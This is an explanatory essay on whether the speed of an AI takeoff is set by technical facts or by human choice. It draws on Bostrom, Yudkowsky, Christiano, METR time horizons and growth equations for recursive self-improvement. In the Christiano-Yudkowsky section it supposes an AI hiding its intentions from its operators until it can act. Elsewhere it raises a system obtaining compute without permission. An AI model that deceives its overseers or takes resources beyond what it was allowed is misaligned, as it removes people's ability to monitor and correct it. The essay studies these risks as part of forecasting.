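# Is the Speed of AI Takeoff Set by Technical Facts or by Choice?

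## What takeoff speed means and what the two answers claim

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The community-written reference entry *AI Takeoff* calls these "hard" and "soft" takeoffs. How fast takeoff goes is a separate question from when it happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a person can expect human-level machines to be very far off and still think that, once they exist, progress to superintelligence will be quick.

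The length of that climb matters because it is the time people would have to notice what was happening and respond. Researchers disagree about what determines it. Some think the speed follows from facts about algorithms, computer chips and the difficulty of research, which people can measure but cannot change by agreement. Others think companies and governments set the speed by choosing what to build, fund, share and forbid.

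### How AI could speed up its own development

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its output. Training uses computing power, or compute, as do running the finished system and testing new methods in experiments. A developer can build a more capable system by using more compute or by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability it gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method matches last year's results with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

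People have done most of this work so far, but AI now does some of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists early cases in which AI systems found better procedures for training neural networks and a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of those networks' computing time. He uses the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing part or all of the work of building better AI systems. His definition is deliberately wide. It covers a system that edits its own files and one that designs an entirely new successor, whether the resulting loop explodes or fizzles out. The word "self" can mislead, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what it refers to. In his account, an improvement loop needs some signal of what counts as better, and a model cannot yet generate good signals for every part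 of its own development.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

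The argument gives a reason to expect that each machine can build a better one, but it leaves open how much better the new machine will be and how long it will take to build. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the gains add up to a finite total and the process stalls. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. Most of the technical debate about takeoff concerns whether something like this premise is true.

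New chip factories normally take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on existing machines the day somebody finds it. Researchers therefore distinguish a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, without more chips or human researchers.

### What the speed is a speed of

Bostrom measures takeoff in calendar time. It begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly greater than the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The "crossover" falls between these points, and after it the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A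 three-year takeoff is moderate by his definition but slow by the one above, so two forecasters who seem to disagree may only be using different labels.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports this prediction in its account of his dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI will arrive smoothly or in jumps.

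But capability and economic impact can grow at different rates. Yudkowsky gives the example of self-driving cars. Governments may take years to approve a technology that already works, so economic output can stay flat while the underlying AI improves quickly. Steady technical progress can also look like an explosion. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It earns a paper in a minor journal the year it climbs from 5 to 15 and transforms society the year it climbs from 66 to 200, although its rate of improvement has not changed.

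The measure a writer picks therefore affects whether takeoff speed seems to be set by technical facts or by choice. Growth in world output depends on licensing rules, hiring habits and investment decisions, so takeoff speed measured that way partly reflects what people allowed. AI capability inside a laboratory reflects fewer such decisions, though it still depends on how many chips the laboratory chose to give its researchers.

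### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom offered a simple way to separate the influences on speed:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative", since nobody has fixed units for any of its three terms. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the same complaint but finds the formula useful for spelling out intuitions and works through its implications.

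Write I for intelligence, and suppose that optimisation power equals αI + β. Here β is the effort of outside researchers and αI is the effort of the system itself, which grows as the system does. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, the formula becomes

dI/dt = (αI + β) ÷ k

and intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate that settles towards α/k. Now let recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements go first and each later one takes a longer search. The numerator and the denominator then grow together, their ratio levels off, and intelligence climbs in a straight line with no explosion. Benthall writes that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence. That is a little unfair, since Bostrom discusses diminishing returns and even compares research to a jigsaw puzzle, which gets harder after the edges are in place and easier again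 near the end. But Benthall's algebra makes plain how much depends on the denominator.

Recalcitrance looks like the technical half of the formula. Bostrom thought it might well be low around human level, and several of his reasons concern resources that would already be available. A machine with the comprehension of a ten-year-old and a computer's reading speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. A project with human-level software could buy more computers and run more copies. These are examples of an overhang, which is unused compute or ideas that allow a sudden jump once the obstacle to using them is gone. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for a reading group on the book, doubted that these resources would still be unused by then, because a project that could gain by reading the internet or buying hardware would do both on its way to human level. Language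 models support her point about reading, since they learn from vast quantities of internet text from the start of their training.

Optimisation power depends much more obviously on decisions. Before the crossover, most of the effort comes from people. Bostrom expects this effort to grow as the promise of the work becomes clear, with researchers working longer hours, projects hiring, and companies buying more compute, unless someone deliberately acts to prevent it. After the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, but in Benthall's version of the formula its owner can still influence α by assigning the system's labour to AI research or to paying customers. Halving the share that goes to research halves the eventual growth rate α/k, just as doubling recalcitrance would.

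How much extra effort speeds up progress is also uncertain. Grace compared public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, with several measures of progress in those technologies, and saw surprisingly little connection. This was a quick look at charts for one field, picked as a first example, so it is weak evidence about AI. It does show why nobody should assume that progress speeds up in proportion to funding.

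Recalcitrance, the resistance to improvement in Bostrom's formula, depends partly on law and custom, so the formula's two terms don't neatly separate technical fact from choice. Bostrom lists regulation among the things that could raise recalcitrance. He imagines software emulations of human brains, or their human supporters, winning limits on copying and a minimum wage for digital workers. Competition could instead undo early restraints.

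### The case that the speed is a technical fact

Yudkowsky made the most developed early case for putting the technical question first. He debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in 2008. The foreword to the collected debate describes their main disagreement as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Hanson expected a gradual change, spread over many inventors and firms, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky presented his 2013 report as a more coherent successor to that exchange. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself.

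He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. What mattered was the multiplication factor k (unrelated to the k above), the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same factor and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky describes three corresponding futures for AI:

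- With k below 1, each round of improvement returns less than it cost, and self-improvement fizzles.
- With k slightly above 1, growth speeds up across the whole economy and no single AI dominates it. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that world output would come to double every month to every year.
- With k well above 1 and short delays, one system rewrites its software or acquires more hardware and pulls far ahead before anyone builds a new chip factory.

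On this picture, enthusiasm and alarm do not change the value of k. Yudkowsky supports a high value with an argument about computer chips, whose power has historically doubled about every eighteen months. That period reflects the speed of human engineers, and he sees no reason for it to stay the same once the engineers are programs running on the chips. In a naive calculation, whose figures Yudkowsky does not believe, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and chip power becomes infinite within three years. He argues that faster researchers should push progress well above the old trend, and that anyone who denies this must explain why chips would become harder to design just when AIs took over the work.

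His other evidence is that human ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve along the way. He admits that this is a drastic simplification, and evolution is a poor guide to what engineers will find difficult. The chip argument is stronger, but it holds only if thinking is what limits chip progress. If factories and physical tests set the pace, faster engineers would not speed it up much.

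Fermi could choose how fast his reaction ran by moving rods that absorbed neutrons. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why people may not have the same control over AI. First, Fermi could pull the rods out in careful steps because he understood uranium, and nobody understands the design of minds nearly so well. Second, a capable agent, unlike uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle, and so do the firms that profit from the agent. For this reason he thinks the problem looks more like economics than like physics or computer science.

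### The case that people choose the speed

The rival argument starts with the human actions that make up a takeoff. A board approves a budget, a chip maker fills an order, an engineer starts a training run, and a manager lets an AI system work on the company's research code. Unlike neutrons in a chain reaction, people can decline to do any of these things, so anyone who gives a growth rate for AI is assuming that people will keep doing them.

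Ord suggests that people could decline through laws, industry standards or a company's own policies that cap the monthly increase in capability, enforce a pause whenever systems reach a certain level, ban some approaches to recursive self-improvement, or require that people keep meaningful control of the process. Bostrom also expects that a state that saw the start of a takeoff lasting months or years could nationalise the project or shut it down. Even Good, besides making a prediction, held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and such advice makes sense only if people could do otherwise.

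This position faces two difficulties. The first is that people may collectively fail to stop something that each of them could decline to do. A company may keep going because its competitors would continue if it stopped. The second is that the number of human decisions per unit of progress falls as AI takes over the work. Before the crossover, a laboratory makes many decisions for every advance, but afterwards it may make only one, which is to leave the system running. That decision matters as long as people control the chips and the electricity, but not if the system can obtain computing power without permission, a possibility that both Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise. So the argument from choice is strongest early in a takeoff and in slow takeoffs. If a takeoff lasts only hours, people have to make any choice that matters before it begins.

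### Three meanings of "a matter of strategy"

People who call takeoff speed a matter of strategy may be making any of three claims. The causal claim is that decisions help determine the speed. The normative claim is that developers and governments should aim for a particular speed, usually a slower one. This claim rests on arguments about which speed is safer. The planning claim is that people must prepare without knowing what the speed will be.

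These claims are largely independent. Someone who thinks that chips and algorithms entirely fix the speed will reject the causal claim, but may care all the more about planning for a speed nobody can change. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that change could come faster than human institutions can deliberate, so some of the work has to happen in advance. Which preparations seem sensible also depends on the expected speed. A fast takeoff would require technical safety methods to be ready before it begins, while a slow one would leave more to gain from building up the ability of governments and companies to steer it. The normative claim does depend on the causal one, because there is no point in aiming at a speed that nobody can affect.

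### Full-effort speed and actual speed

Separating two meanings of "speed" clarifies much of the disagreement. Yudkowsky proposed asking how fast an agent could improve itself if it tried as hard as it could and faced only existing obstacles. These include ordinary computer security but not a hypothetical worldwide agency for suppressing self-improving AI. He wanted to prevent a common evasion, in which someone argues that an intelligence explosion does not matter because regulators would stop it, and then that regulators do not matter because an explosion is impossible.

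His question concerns a single agent, but it can be extended to the whole field by considering how fast takeoff would go if developers pushed as hard as they could. This full-effort speed is the upper limit on the actual speed, which also depends on what developers and governments decide. If a full-effort takeoff would last thirty years, even reckless developers couldn't produce a fast one, and the technical view is nearly the full explanation. If it would last three weeks, the actual takeoff might last three weeks or thirty years, depending mostly on people's decisions. High returns to self-improvement therefore let choices affect takeoff speed more, provided that people make them in time. Yudkowsky draws a similar conclusion when he associates larger returns with "increased policy-dependent variance".

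The ceiling depends on how many chips exist when takeoff begins and on which methods researchers have already found. Earlier decisions shaped both, so the ceiling is also partly a result of choice.

Actual speed is open to evidence. What companies and governments will decide is an empirical question, though not one about computer science. Economists and political scientists study such behaviour, and a free decision can still be predictable, as when a firm with a strong rival declines to slow down. Some regularities that seem technical may even result from decisions. In a footnote about the steady doubling of chip power, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the trend its industry expected, even though the difficulty of making better chips rose and fell unevenly. He had not checked this, but if he is right, people at Intel made those spending decisions,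 and a researcher could in principle find evidence of them.

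## Whether capability arrives smoothly or in jumps

If AI ability rises smoothly, developers and governments can learn from weaker systems before they face much stronger ones, whereas a jump would force them to make the important decisions beforehand, with little to learn from. To find out which is more likely, researchers have studied how AI performance changes with the resources used to build it, and how successive models have performed since 2019.

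### Scaling laws

The most consistent pattern in the field is in how well language models predict text. In training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word and receives a penalty based on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for a probability of one quarter. The model's loss is its average penalty over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources used in training.

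Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models of many sizes and plotted loss against training compute. Both axes were logarithmic, so that equal distances represent equal multiples. The most efficient models fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers what remains by another 11%. Later versions of the formula add a minimum loss, because no amount of compute would make every word of human writing predictable.

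Researchers have not settled why the line is so straight. One proposal is that text contains an enormous number of patterns, a few common and most rare. A small model learns the common ones. More compute lets a model learn rarer ones, each of which reduces the loss by less. On this account, a model may acquire any single skill quite suddenly while its average performance over millions of skills improves smoothly.

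Scaling curves are accurate enough to plan with. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

People use AI to complete tasks, and success at a task can rise abruptly while loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent leaps come from such all-or-nothing scoring. When they switched to measures that give partial credit, the leaps mostly became gradual improvements. The leaps still matter in practice, because someone who needs a working program gets little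 from one that is nearly right.

### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano made the best-known case for smooth progress in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that somebody will build a slightly weaker AI before anybody builds an extraordinarily capable one, because a worse version of something is easier to build. The weaker AI would have almost as large an effect on the world, so extraordinary AI should arrive in a world that lesser AI has already transformed. He therefore expects world output to double over four years before it doubles in one year. Likewise, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He thinks the history of technology supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Even so, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

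Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions of a technology come first but argues that they have much less effect. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical but could not yet sustain a chain reaction. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky expects similar thresholds in AI. A system able to hide 95% of its intentions from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one able to hide all of them could act.

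Yudkowsky's favourite example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first step changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could still produce large gains in those abilities. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and would quickly adopt a simple change that made their products ten times better. Yudkowsky replies that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power stations either, yet a brain shaped for chipping flint and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build them. He concludes that small design changes can sometimes bring very wide abilities.

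Christiano's answer is persuasive about improvements that companies know how to look for, but less so about a method nobody has thought of yet. The two men disagree mainly about how likely such a method is.

They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Yudkowsky complained that a historian can always find some quantity that rose smoothly before a breakthrough, even though nobody at the time knew to watch it. Supporters of gradual progress complained in turn that the fast-takeoff view fits any history up to the takeoff itself. In 2023 one of them gave a numerical example of how the evidence should count. Suppose believers in a fast takeoff think AI's annual revenue just before it could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. Once revenue passes $1 billion without a takeoff, a third of those possibilities are ruled out, and the odds should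 shift by a factor of 3/2 towards the gradual view. A critic objected that belief in a fast takeoff implies no such forecast, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. The objection is fair, but if the fast-takeoff view implies no forecast about the years before a takeoff, those years can't count as evidence for it.

A better test is to choose a measure first and then see where later systems fall.

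### METR's time horizons

The most widely cited measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and AI systems usually finish the same task several times faster.

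METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's probability of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that probability is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

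When METR published the measure in March 2025, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put it at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together. METR issued another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

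This looks more like Christiano's view than Yudkowsky's. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Companies did expand reinforcement learning, and several also completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but no very large jump followed.

The measurements are least certain for the best models, where a jump would matter most. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its full set and estimated how long the others take. In May it warned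 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A model could have jumped well ahead of the trend that spring without the tests showing it.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

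Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes early the next year. Models thus passed through this easier range just when the trend seemed to speed up, so some of the acceleration may be an artefact of the scale. This can't explain the later growth to a working week.

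### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the number of benchmarks at 37. A single test stops being informative when models approach full marks, but an index can keep rising as harder tests replace easier ones. Progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's faster trend comes only from its choice of coding tasks.

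An index still doesn't show how big a step is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model a leap or a small increment requires a scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. His argument is a more exact form of Yudkowsky's complaint about choosing a graph after the fact, and it undermines claims of sudden jumps as much as claims of smooth growth.

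Whether a new model looks like a jump can depend on how its capability is measured. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, made about six months of ordinary progress in two months. Outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale found it roughly on the existing trend. The required level of reliability also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend for tasks it completed half the time, but on or slightly below it for tasks it completed 80% of the time.

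### A sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

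On this test, models went from near-total failure to competence in eight months, while METR's horizons kept to a steady exponential. Both can be true because, as in the twenty-step task, progress barely shows in the score until a model can put enough correct steps together, and then the score rises quickly through most of the scale. Developers also had a target to work towards once the test was public. So the result is good evidence that a particular ability can arrive within months, but weaker evidence that the underlying technology jumped.

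GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The adaptation accounts for nearly 30 percentage points. Many people would call a difference of about that size between two models a leap.

### Tests and real work

Most of these tests have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update added open-ended tasks, and the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch found a similar gap when it gave six models real work from its own office. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met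 the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates from Epoch's index that the best models in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's. Because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, the exact ratios deserve little weight. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

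This matters for takeoff because AI research mixes checkable work, such as coding, with open-ended work that requires judgement. Coding ability could climb smoothly while poor judgement still holds research back. If judgement then improved, research as a whole might speed up abruptly, as a long task does when its last unreliable step becomes reliable. If judgement improved slowly, the coding trend would make takeoff look closer than it is.

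### How developers affect the size of a step

The relation between compute and loss is a technical fact that a company can't change by choice, although its researchers may find a better method. But the company decides how much to increase compute from one model to the next. GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI could have built and released several models in between.

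Mythos Preview may be a recent case. Todd thinks the most likely explanations for its high score are chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such an increase brings forward capability that would otherwise have come later, but a company can't keep making increases that large. Todd doubts that AI's help with research explains the result, though METR later found that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

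The faster trend since 2024 may also be partly due to a decision about where to spend compute. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of it to companies' expansion of reinforcement learning, which was easy to scale up while it used only a small share of their compute. The essay predicted that the seven-month pace would return during 2026 or 2027 as that share grew. The November figure of 3.6 months does not yet show that slowdown.

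Release dates shape what everyone outside the company sees. If two developers both double their systems' horizons every four months, one that releases a model every four months will show the public a doubling each time. One that releases a model once a year will show an eightfold increase, even though the underlying progress is the same. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without offering it to the general public. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the older trend. Outsiders who could use only the released models would have seen smooth progress while some people inside the company were working with the stronger system.

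Smooth progress can still be very fast. If a horizon of one 40-hour working week doubles every seven months, it reaches about eleven weeks of work after two years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about two years of work in the same time. The trend also doesn't have to stay steady. Cotra points out that people usually split a project of several months into smaller pieces, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might, with good enough coordination, handle projects of almost any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well takes an understanding of the whole. Even if the horizon keeps growing at its current pace, a law that takes a year to pass would apply to systems with ten times the horizon of those the government had in mind.

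## The feedback loop and the condition for runaway growth

People did most of the research behind the trends in time horizons and benchmark scores. To work out what would happen if AI systems did that research instead, researchers have used an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. With one substitution, the equation gives a condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating.

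### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In Jones's equation, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them work on the same problem or spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same researchers improve it by only half as large a percentage each year.

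With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes percentage growth fall as A rises. According to Ord, Jones argues that technology kept growing exponentially anyway because better technology supported a growing population, and the extra people made up for the growing difficulty of further progress.

AI could add researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI systems do all the research, using an amount of compute C. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

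dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The power of A here is the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate keeps rising. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, A keeps growing, but its growth rate keeps falling.

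*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases the condition on the combined strength of feedback loops. In the simple model, one loop runs directly from existing software to new ideas and has strength 1 − β. Traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors have a loop of this kind, with a measured strength well below 1. The second loop runs through AI labour and has strength λ. With human labour and compute fixed, acceleration sustains itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

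### Two quantities called r

λ exceeds β exactly when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This follows because, if A grows at a steady percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A rises in proportion to L^(λ/β). If r is 1.2, doubling the research input doubles efficiency 1.2 times. Under full automation, AI labour also doubles 1.2 times, which is more than the initial doubling of research input. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the ratio is attractive to researchers because they can try to infer it from how fast algorithms and research inputs grew in the past.

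Papers use the letter r for two different quantities. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for the ratio λ/β in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent p. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so confusing them doesn't affect conclusions about whether growth accelerates, but it can affect estimates of how quickly. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. The mistake is easy to miss when β is close to 1, because the two numbers are then nearly equal. In an illustration by Chan and colleagues, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, and both quantities are about 1.39.

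### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 6 months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, and the time they take depends on β:

| β | Returns ratio r | Growth exponent p | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | about 3 months | about 45 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
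| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | about 15 months | about 100 months |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. The first three doublings take a total of about 17, 18 and 20 months in the three cases, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. Even the fizzling case produces a thousandfold gain in a little over eight years. If that gain were enough to carry AI from human level to far beyond it, takeoff would take less than a decade even with r below 1.

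The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) writes this difference as β(r − 1). If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, r would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take about 35 months instead of 45.

The totals also scale with the first doubling. If it took 2 months, they would be 15, 20 and 33 months. Automation could shorten the first doubling considerably by adding a great deal of labour at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands of human ones. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress 63 times as fast. Such an increase is far outside the range in which anyone has tested the equation. Chan and colleagues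 point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, and that even a very large number of researchers would have to solve some problems in sequence.

The step from efficiency to labour is also less secure than it looks in the algebra. It works well if A measures how little compute a finished AI system needs to run, since halving that compute allows twice as many copies. But much software progress makes systems more capable instead of reducing the compute they need. Chan and colleagues keep the equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to such gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case better systems would add more to research than the equation allows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*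 (2026) separates capability, defined as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, defined as research output per unit of compute on the tasks it already performs.

Ord calls the standard result a "labour explosion" for this reason. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, with and without an asymptote

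When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's naive calculation about chips, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the example with β at 0.5, they would all be complete after about 90 months. The curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical asymptote at that date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite this way. The usual view is that the equation might fit well for a while and then fail. Li and colleagues recall a precedent from 1960, when three researchers fitted a curve with an asymptote to two thousand years of world population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed, so it had stopped fitting the population by then.

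Ord's paper asks whether accelerating growth has to head for an asymptote at all. He replaces the power of A with any function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A rises without limit as A rises. To find out whether there is an asymptote, work out how long the whole climb takes. At a speed of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

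t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A reaches every level before the date t*, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. If it is infinite, there is no such date. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.1 but infinite for f(A) = A log A, because the total time then grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without bound. Growth under A log A is still faster than any exponential, since the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising.

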